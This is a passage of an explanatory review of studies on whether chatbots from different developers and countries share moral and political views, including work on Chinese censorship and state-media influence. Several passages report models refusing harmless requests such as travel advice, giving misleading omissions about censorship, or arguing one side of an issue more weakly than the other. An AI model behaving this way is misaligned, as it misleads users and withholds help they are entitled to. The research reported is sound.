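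Researchers can still detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and two models that accept both must share an error. The same check works for moral advice. If a chatbot tells the father that his daughter is obliged to stay and tells the daughter that she isn't, it has made a mistake whatever the truth about family duty.

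In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such contradictions accounted for 30–78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the data. In the remaining cases, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Advisers that consistently gave too little weight to family duty would also pass this check.

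## Whether different models hold the same moral and political views

Most moral and political questions have no answer key, so researchers compare models' answers with one another and with people's. A model may not hold views the way a person does, so "view" here means the position its answers tend to support.

An adviser can steer someone through its verdict, its reasons or its choice of what to mention. Suppose three chatbots all tell the woman with the frail father that she may take the job abroad. One might still appeal to her right to choose and another to the quality of the care agency. Or all three might decline to give a verdict, yet fail to ask whether she ever promised her father that she would stay.

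### Ways of measuring a model's views

The most common tool is a questionnaire. Researchers give a model a list of policies or principles, have it choose from a few fixed answers, and compare its answers with those of voters or politicians. This is cheap to run and easy to score, but it forces a choice where a chatbot would normally hedge. Other researchers describe a dilemma and ask who is at fault, or describe a real law and ask for a yes or a no. Some ask for an article or essay and use software to judge which side it favours. Such writing tasks are closer to how people use chatbots, but the software introduces errors.

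There is much more evidence about the moral verdicts models reach than about what they notice or leave out. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, 33 asked for reasons, and 23 tested whether models could tell which facts of a case mattered. Almost all used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant facts.

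### Why answers shift with the wording

A model's answer can change even when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They had four models from different developers judge each story, then edited the stories and asked again. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. Randomness could explain that many changes, because the models contradicted themselves on 4–13% of stories when given the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

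The instructions mattered even more. On a smaller set of stories, the researchers tried asking for the explanation before the verdict, or putting the instructions in the system prompt. Verdicts under two such versions matched only 67.6% of the time. The models could choose from several verdicts, including that everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers had deliberately included many stories of those two kinds, so verdicts would probably match more often on typical stories.

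Answers to short, simple questions seem to be more stable. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, reworded ten yes-or-no scenarios. Each of five newer models gave the same verdict on both versions at least nine times out of ten.

These effects complicate comparisons between developers' models. If the form of a question pushes every model toward the same answer, a researcher can mistake the result for a shared opinion. Models that react differently to the form may also appear to disagree about morality when they have only interpreted the question differently.

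### Sixty-six models on Swiss policy

One of the broadest comparisons is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler gave 66 models from 27 families a questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. The models answered 67 policy questions in German, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage. They could choose yes, rather yes, rather no or no. Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger house of the Swiss parliament.

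All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the parliament's average, nearest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. On the main left–right scale, they differed less from one another than the members of four of the six largest parties did. Barmettler found no sign that a model's country of origin, openness or release date affected its position.

Barmettler also compared 19 flagship models, each from a different family. Pairs of these models agreed 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for pairs of politicians from the same party. These percentages aren't the share of questions on which two respondents gave the same answer. The formula converts the four answers to 100, 75, 25 and 0 and works with squared differences:

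agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

A pair that gave identical answers to 62 questions and completely opposite answers to the other 5 would score about 92.5%. A pair that differed by one step on every question, with one always answering "yes" and the other "rather yes", would score about 93.8%. The gap between the models and the party colleagues is equivalent to complete opposition on two or three of the 67 questions.

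The formula also favours respondents who avoid strong answers. Two respondents on opposite sides lose four times as much agreement when they answer "yes" and "no" as when they answer "rather yes" and "rather no". If models choose the milder answers more often than politicians do, they could score higher on agreement while taking opposite sides just as often.

The models were clearly to the left of parliament in nine of 13 policy categories, but ethics wasn't one of the nine, so a shared political lean on this questionnaire doesn't establish a shared moral one.

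### Real referendums

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked for a yes or no answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time in German, which left eight models.

On the questionnaire, these eight models had generally agreed most with the left and least with the right. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with the Centre party and the centre-right Liberals. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, and with the Liberals by only 6. Some of the drop comes from the referendums having two possible answers instead of four, but that wouldn't explain why it was so much larger for the left. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums, though with only eight models, a link could easily go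 undetected.

Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but reject specific changes once they see the details. Another possibility is that they remembered the referendum results. Barmettler argues that memory couldn't explain the move to the centre, because knowing the outcome doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. This seems wrong, because a model that always picks the winning side agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and in Switzerland the centre parties usually win. Barmettler found no clear drop in the models' match with the voters on referendums held after their release, but there were few of these. Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had eight each.

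The referendums also weaken the claim that all models hold the same views. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the popular outcome on 97.9% of the 48 votes and xAI's Grok 4.20 on only 60.4%. GPT-5.4 therefore picked the losing side once and Grok 19 times, so a Swiss voter who consulted both would have got conflicting advice on 18 to 20 votes. The model with the second-best match picked the losing side twice, so a voter who consulted it and GPT-5.4 would have got conflicting advice on three votes at most.

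But this kind of disagreement may not be very useful. Grok answered no on 45 of the 48 votes and Mistral's model on 40, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. An adviser that rejects nearly everything will often contradict the others, but a voter learns little about a particular proposal from its answer.

### Where neutral falls

Chatbots can also influence people without giving a verdict, for example by tilting an account that is supposed to be balanced. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested for this in 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, healthcare and AI regulation. They repeated the same procedure for each of the 2,464 combinations:

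1. The model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten that were meant to be neutral.
2. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers fitted a formula to these numbers that separated the supporting passages from the opposing ones.
3. They used the formula to score which side each neutral passage resembled more. The average score was the model's neutral point for that language and topic.

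Most of the variation did not come from the choice of model, since about 88% of it was among neutral passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the prompts, because each passage came from a different prompt and removing the randomness from the model's writing barely reduced the variation. "Wording" here includes genre and emphasis, as one prompt might ask for a news article on the costs of a policy and another for an editorial on its ethics. At most 45% of the variation among these passages comes from effects that a prompt had on all the models alike. The rest must come from reactions peculiar to one model or from noise in the scoring.

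The remaining 12% of the variation was systematic. Language accounted for about 62% of this part, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%, so language explained about 7% of all the variation and the choice of model between 1% and 2%. No language leaned consistently to one side. A language that moved the neutral point towards supporters on one topic often moved it towards opponents on another. The models tended to shift in the same direction, and the average of any ten predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

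Part of this shared pattern could come from the translations, since every model received the same translated phrases. To gauge this, the researchers measured the effect of using a near-synonym in the prompt, such as "regarding" instead of "about". Changing one of these words moved the neutral point by 0.16 units on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. To explain the whole language effect, a translation would therefore have to distort the prompt more than a synonym does.

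A bigger obstacle to concluding that the models share the same views is that the researchers measured each model's neutral point relative to the two cases that model had written. If one model makes a bold case for immigration and another makes a timid one, both could place neutral halfway between their own extremes and still write very different articles. The low share for the choice of model means only that the models place neutral at a similar point within their own ranges.

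A second test avoids this problem. The researchers had a Gemini model judge whether each model had been equally helpful with matching requests to support and oppose a position. It rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs uneven. All 11 models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and all favoured supporters much more often than opponents. On those topics, the supporting side argued for gender policies, migration and environmental policies, which is consistent with the leftward lean on the Swiss questionnaire. Judge models from two other developers disagreed about how common unevenness was, but also found that it was worst on these topics and favoured the same side.

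Someone who asks any of these models for the best case against an environmental policy could therefore get a weaker argument than someone who asks for the best case in favor. The opposing passages also contained more hedging in every language.

Older models show a similar uniformity in *IssueBench* (2025), which covers eight models from four families. *IssueBench* inserted 212 political issues into 1,000 realistic requests for writing help and classified the stance of each reply. On average, no two models differed by more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 (they took each stance equally often) to 1 (they never took the same stance). The clearest exceptions were two issues in Chinese politics.

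The researchers also had data on American voters for 20 of the issues. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them, and sometimes went further than either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, while the models consistently opposed it. On a scale from −1 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support, Democrats scored −0.04 and the largest model from each family scored between −0.51 and −0.47. The convex hull condition fails here, because any weighted average of those four models must also fall within that range, and so no combination of them would come close to the balance of opinion in either party.

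### Verdicts on moral dilemmas

Leading models usually agree on moral verdicts as well. Madur gave 100 short scenarios, ranging from runaway trolleys to autonomous weapons, to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All five gave the same verdict on 79 of the scenarios.

The other 21 scenarios were selected for disagreement, which is the main reason Madur describes agreement on them as near chance. When five models split on a yes-or-no question, six of the ten possible pairs agree if the split is four to one, and four agree if it is three to two. The average was 5.4 pairs, which implies a four-to-one split on about 15 scenarios and a three-to-two split on only about six. The disputed scenarios included torturing a prisoner to find a bomb and editing the genes of embryos, which philosophers also dispute. Many of the scenarios were classics, so the models could have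 learned the standard answers from textbooks.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with people, which Madur didn't do. On 500 items selected from the ETHICS dataset, pairs of models from among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same verdict 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 88.1% for pairs of human annotators. There were only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, so members of the general public would probably disagree with each other more.

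Models are also more predictable than people on divisive questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment with dilemmas in which a driverless car must choose whom to endanger. Larger models mostly had the same preferences as the public but applied them almost without exception. If 60% of people favour one option, five randomly chosen people would all agree about 9% of the time, while five models that always choose the majority's option would agree every time.

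*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in 1,618 real dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. The study compared the share of people who found someone's behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The best single models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well when people agreed, but when people were evenly divided they often settled on one answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. Combining answers from all ten models reduced the average gap to 22 points, but it was still about 30 on the most disputed dilemmas. Consulting several models therefore recovered only a little of the disagreement among people.

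### Where developers differ

Models diverge more when a request forces them to choose between two good things. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a user wants a short, punchy claim with no caveats, for a board meeting, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. The researchers scored how strongly 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI favoured each of the competing values. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

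The models' priorities differed consistently by developer. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini tended to put emotional depth first, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to put efficiency first. The pattern was less clear for other values, including social equity and personal wellbeing.

The researchers designed the requests to be difficult and often gave the user a strong opinion, so these figures don't mean that models disagree on a quarter of ordinary questions. Many of the differences are also about whether to do what the user asks, not about what is right. Even so, these differences could affect moral advice. The daughter might get a long discussion of her guilt from one chatbot and a list of care agencies from another.

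Differences between developers don't help much if all their models' views differ from the user's in the same direction. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six developers to rate how wrong the minor offences in 116 scenarios were. The scenarios came from an earlier survey of a representative sample of Americans. Each involves either a mere breach of social convention or one category from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

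On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other, and OpenAI's were especially lenient about disloyalty. The newer and more capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the public's judgments than their predecessors, while those from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer.

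The models on such a panel may therefore all lean against loyalty. The loyalty scenarios include one about an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, so it isn't clear how far the lean applies to the daughter. The models in Kirgis's comparison probably recognise disloyalty but don't consider it very serious. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined the internal activity of 14 open models and found that they distinguish the foundations in much the way people do, even before post-training.

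### The reasons models give

Machidon and colleagues also compared the reasons that annotators and models chose from a fixed list. For everyday wrongs, the list contained ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. When respondents could choose several principles, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both chose by the number that at least one chose. If one chose harm and honesty and the other chose harm and respect, the overlap would be one third.

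| Reasons compared | Annotators with each other | Three leading models with each other | Annotators with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 42.0% | 68.7% | 35.0% |
| Principles at stake when someone gives an excuse | 26.5% | 47.8% | 23.5% |
| Main judgement of the excuse | 63.2% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Why someone deserves something or not | 72.7% | 76.0% | 64.8% |

The leading models' choices of principles were more alike than the annotators', and this gap was much wider than for verdicts. The difference was small on questions of desert. The last column also includes four smaller open models, so it isn't a direct comparison with the leading three.

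When people judged excuses for not doing something, they cited keeping promises more often than any other principle (26.9% of their choices). The models cited it much less and put more emphasis on harm, respect and justice, a difference that bears directly on family duty. If the daughter has promised to look after her father, three chatbots might each discuss whether leaving would harm him and give little weight to the promise. In many cases they could still reach the same verdict as most people, so a test that compared only verdicts would miss the difference.

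Madur found more variety in the ethical theories that models named for their verdicts. Gemini labeled about 59% of its verdicts utilitarian, meaning they aimed at the best overall consequences. GPT-5.5 labeled 41–45% of its own deontological, or based on duties and rules. But these labels may not mean much. Switching on the models' reasoning mode, which lets them work through a question before answering, changed the label on 9–19% of scenarios and the verdict on only 1–9%. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Those reasons still matter for steering because users read them.

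### Considerations that go unmentioned

Russo and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts in their own words, which comes closer to showing what a model would bring up by itself than a fixed list of reasons does. They used software to identify the values in these explanations and in the Reddit users' comments, and grouped them into 60 categories. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists. The models mostly repeated these common values and rarely mentioned others, such as child welfare and good communication.

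Autonomy, a person's freedom to run their own life, made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. This gap fits the worry that every chatbot will treat the daughter's decision as a matter of individual choice. If none of their answers mentions what her father gave up for her, even a careful comparison won't prompt her to think of it. The gap doesn't prove that the models give autonomy too much weight, since Reddit users aren't a moral standard and mentioning a value often isn't the same as deciding by it.

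## How far Chinese and Western models disagree

A user who gets similar moral advice from several American chatbots could also ask a Chinese one, whose developer answers to a different government and may have different customers in mind. How much the Chinese chatbot's advice differs depends heavily on the question.

### How models describe political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from eight countries without asking any of them for an opinion. They picked 3,991 political figures from recent history and worked in the six official languages of the United Nations:

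1. They asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets.
2. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.
3. They labelled the figures with political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 labels.

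A scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for about 55% of the variation in these averages. Answers to prompts in English, French and Spanish tended to fall at the progressive end and describe figures associated with human rights, equality and the environment relatively warmly. Answers to prompts in Chinese described figures friendly to China more warmly. A second scale, with criticism of China at one end, accounted for a further 11%.

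The developer's region had a broadly similar effect to the language. Western models, for example, favoured figures associated with human rights and minority groups. But the widest regional gap was between the Arab models and all the others, not between the Chinese and Western models.

Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Because both the language and the developer differ in this comparison, it doesn't show how much each contributed. The regional averages separate the two effects better, but they cover only the languages that each model supports, so language may still explain part of the gap between regions.

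Models from the same country differed too. Among the American ones, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures and xAI's Grok the least. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok. Among the Chinese ones, Baidu's model favoured figures associated with central planning and leaned towards China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen leaned more towards the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one.

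### Chinese rules and what models leave out

Chinese developers also work under rules about what their models may say. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, describes the main ones, which took effect in August 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or separatism, or harm the nation's image. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the Central European research institute CEIAS. The regulator also audits models, and during a 2025 campaign it reported that companies had strengthened their filters for sensitive content.

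Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. Many concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects the Chinese government is known to censor. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, but Baichuan's model and ChatGLM each had a rate of about 8%, within the American models' range of 6–10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the system that blocks foreign websites and described the government as managing the internet according to law.

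Pan and Xu give two reasons to think that government rules explain much of the gap. The gap was far smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering. And although every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, the language mattered much less than the model's origin.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. To check that a topic was less sensitive, Pan and Xu made sure that Baidu's censored search engine had information about it. Chinese models may have answered questions on those topics more readily because their training data contained more about them. But this wouldn't explain why they also refused sensitive questions in English, a language with plenty of text on the same events. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the comparison released before the rules took effect, refused least, but it also came from a university, which may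 explain the difference. Pan and Xu caution that they haven't shown that the rules caused the refusals.

### Agreement outside Beijing's concerns

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) reports the stances of nine models on 24 issues. Five were about China: its treatment of minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, its claims in the South China Sea and its artificial islands. DeepSeek's answers supported Beijing's position on all five, against the majority of models each time.

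On the other 19, DeepSeek disagreed with the majority only once, when it sided with Russia against Japan over the Kuril Islands. It agreed with most of the others that Ukraine was in the right in its war with Russia, that religion should have no role in organising politics, and that promoting democracy is good foreign policy. Four of the nine models came from OpenAI, so the majority view is partly one company's view. Even so, adding DeepSeek to a panel of American models would have introduced very few new positions except on China.

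This is how Buyl and colleagues can find differences between regions while Barmettler finds that a model's country of origin didn't predict its position on Swiss policy. A Chinese regulator has no obvious reason to care whether Switzerland adopts a national minimum wage. Barmettler also asked the questions only in German, so the test couldn't detect differences that appear mainly in Chinese. Barmettler warns of a "diversity illusion", in which a market with many suppliers offers only one political outlook, but this warning applies better to Swiss domestic policy than to Tibet.

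### Family, duty and personal life

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on two moral surveys with those of thousands of people in both countries. In one survey, respondents rate how well statements about care, loyalty, authority and other moral concerns describe them. In the other, they rate how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and parents beating children.

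All 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey about actions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. That gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. On the other survey, a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Prompting in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, narrowed the gap only slightly.

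The Chinese and American models, like the American respondents, rated homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. If anything, the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. The models and the American respondents also rated statements about avoiding harm to others as describing them very well, while the Chinese respondents gave those statements only average ratings.

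For the woman with the frail father, the results on loyalty and authority may matter more. When Haslett and colleagues removed the statements about those two concerns, the models became more similar to people from both countries. This suggests that the models weigh loyalty and authority differently from both Chinese people and Americans, which fits Kirgis's finding that models judge disloyalty more leniently than the American public does. If so, a Chinese adviser would probably share the tendency she most needs another adviser to correct.

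The surveys have limits. Chinese people's answers to the questionnaire about moral concerns vary so much that the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison that found the opposite pattern, in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini showed individualist values and two Chinese models showed collectivist ones. That comparison measured the models against only 30 Chinese university students.

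Chinese models also differ from one another. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) used a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that scores countries on six cultural dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 was closer to the United States than to China under all six prompting methods. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also found that DeepSeek's acceptance of hierarchy was low and close to the American level, but that Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension. A user who wants a more traditional view of what children owe their parents might therefore get it from Qwen but not from DeepSeek. Buyl and colleagues' results might suggest the reverse, since they found Qwen to be the more internationally minded Chinese model.

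Few studies directly compare Chinese and Western models on animals or future generations. The closest figures come from dilemmas that force a choice between two good things. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which Chinese and Western models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of cases, the long term over the short term in 84%, and the community over the individual in 72%. These are averages across all the models, so they don't show how the two groups differ, and "long term" could mean a company's next decade or the lives of people not yet born. The strong preference for truth over loyalty fits the other evidence that models give loyalty little weight.

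### How a model can be pro-Beijing and morally American

Training could explain both results. Haslett and colleagues suspect that Chinese models get much of their moral outlook from English text, from distillation of American models, and from the common practice of training models to be harmless. Chinese developers could then change answers on subjects their government cares about and leave the rest alone.

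Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which national leanings appear. They compared the base version of seven small open models with the finished chatbot. Each model read about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that a model's judgment of the act itself wouldn't look like bias for or against a country. A score of zero is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

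| Chinese model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly neutral to favouring China by about 18 to 1. It favoured China most strongly over Japan and the United States, and much less over Indonesia. Two of the other Chinese models also moved towards China, but only as far as neutral, and Yi moved slightly away. The early version of GLM, one of those two, may already have had some post-training. All three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, moved against China. With only seven models, the link between a developer's home country and the direction of the shift is suggestive at best.

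A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate through the text they are trained on. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Most of the matching pages weren't on known government or news sites, so removing those sites from the training data would leave most of the material in place.

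The researchers then trained an American model, Llama 2, on some of this news. When asked questions in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on similar events had a weaker effect.

Commercial models show the same tendency. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, human judges who didn't know which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. A comparison of 37 other countries found that where the press was less free, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, but together with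 the training experiment it makes a fairly strong case that state media affects Western models.

Bladon and Bent attribute national bias to post-training rather than training text, which seems to conflict with this, but their results suggest both matter. Before post-training, all seven of their models were at least slightly more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. They also concede that a multiple-choice test may miss leanings a model has already learned.

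A Chinese speaker who consults ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek may therefore see less contrast than an English speaker would. Asking again in another language could help, since Amayuelas and colleagues found that language affected where models placed the neutral point more than the choice of model did. Alali and colleagues asked models about disputes between countries in both sides' languages, and the models changed sides in about 37% of cases. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o mini favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

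### Local norms in Western models and elsewhere

Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural idea, and they don't treat Western models as a neutral standard from which the others depart. The evidence gives them some support. Western models favour figures whom Western liberals tend to admire, answer moral surveys like Americans, and became less favourable to China in post-training. Mistral's model favoured France when prompted in French but not in English, though this comparison is unreliable because the model so often failed to choose either option in English.

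Western models don't always side with their own governments, however. All nine models tested by Alali and colleagues called American foreign policy imperialist. A liberal slant also has a different effect from a refusal, because a user can argue with a chatbot that gives too little weight to tradition but can't learn about a dissident from one that won't discuss him.

Models from other regions may add more to a panel than Chinese ones do. The two Arab models in Buyl and colleagues' comparison rated figures associated with equality, minority rights and multiculturalism less favourably than the other models did. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was unusually progressive when prompted in French or Spanish. If all the models on a panel lean against tradition, an Arab model might supply the opposite lean that averaging requires. But Teuken and one of the Arab models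 are very small, so they probably make more mistakes.

### What a state-directed adviser is worth

An adviser that promotes its government's position can still be useful. Someone trying to understand the South China Sea dispute could ask DeepSeek for Beijing's case and an American model for the case against it. Because the Chinese rules are public, users also have a better idea of DeepSeek's bias on this subject than of most chatbots' biases. They can discount answers that favour Beijing and give more weight to any that criticise Beijing.

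Consulting competing advisers works much better for arguments than for facts. If one adviser reports abuses in Xinjiang and another calls the reports unfounded, a user who splits the difference may end up further from the truth than one who consulted only the first. In that case, the second adviser has added steering. DeepSeek was also hard to argue out of its position. In one exchange, Alali and colleagues included evidence of abuses in the question, and DeepSeek again replied that the allegations were unfounded. It did change its stance on Xinjiang under two of the four other ways of asking, but never on the other four China questions.

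An outright refusal is less misleading than an omission, because the user can see it and ask someone else. Omissions are harder to notice, especially for people who know little about the subject. A student who reads that the government manages the internet according to law may not realize that anything is missing. Models may also refuse questions that don't look political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Products that other companies have built on Chinese models may have the same gaps.

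This matters little in the daughter's case, because no government bans chatbots from discussing her father. It could matter a great deal in a long reflection. Suppose the international body dividing up the resources of space asks whether distant settlements should be free to declare independence. A developer that must not appear to support separatism might train its model to avoid the question or to treat unity as obviously good. An adviser from another political system could expose the omission, provided its own developer wasn't under similar pressure.

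Buyl and colleagues see the variety among models as healthy for democracy and suggest that governments may want to encourage home-grown models that reflect local views. That would make the world's AI advisers more diverse, but not necessarily the ones that any one person consults. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so many of the people who could learn most from comparing it with a Chinese chatbot can't easily do so.

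## Whether one model can stand in for many advisers

Someone who can't easily consult another developer's chatbot can try to get several opinions from the one they have. The simplest way is to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers, which is called a sampled ensemble. Another is persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person or from a particular viewpoint. In more elaborate methods, one model plays all the members of a parliament, each representing a moral theory, or a large model draws on small ones trained on different communities' writing.

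*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three goals for such a system. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user picks. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does, so if 60% of that population thinks the woman with the frail father should stay, the model advises her to stay 60% of the time.

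Each goal has its own problems. A model that presents every view within a chosen range may create a false balance if that range is too wide. Steering a model with broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Someone has to choose which population a model should match, and the model will then repeat that population's common opinions most often, even harmful ones.

### Asking repeatedly or in character

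A language model writes by giving each possible next word fragment a probability and then picking one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Repeated answers are nearly identical at a temperature of zero and vary more as the setting rises, until they eventually stop making sense.

Suppose the daughter asks the model in 20 separate conversations whether she may take the job abroad. If 17 of the answers are yes, she learns how strongly the model favours going, but not whether going is right. If she asks the model to answer as a hospice nurse, a Confucian scholar and a career coach, she may get more varied advice, but her choice of characters will largely determine what she hears.

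Raising the temperature and having models write as particular people didn't work well on older models. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had models review 742 books. Human reviewers' average opinions ranged from very negative to very positive, while one Llama model's reviews were almost all positive. Neither method restored the human range.

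Varied instructions can still make one model more useful. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, a 2026 paper, gave a model 12 prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof. Together, the prompts produced more accurate verdicts than the best single prompt run 12 times, because their votes were less correlated. Merging the 12 into one long prompt lost most of the benefit. A user who wants several moral viewpoints may therefore do better to ask for each in a separate conversation, although moral arguments are much harder to check than proofs.

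### A parliament of moral theories

The philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed the moral parliament as a way to make decisions when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets influence in proportion to how likely one thinks it is, and its delegates bargain and vote. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an automated version in which AI models draft, rewrite and score answers on behalf of each theory. With delegates for deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (the best overall consequences) and virtue ethics (good character), the daughter's question might go like this:

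1. Each delegate drafts an answer. The deontologist tells her to keep any promise she made to her father, the utilitarian tells her to go if an agency can look after him well, and the virtue ethicist asks what a grateful daughter would do.
2. Each draft passes through the other delegates in turn. They rewrite it to fit their own theories while trying to keep it acceptable to the rest.
3. Every delegate scores every finished draft from 0 to 1.
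4. The system multiplies each score by the user's confidence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the draft with the highest total.

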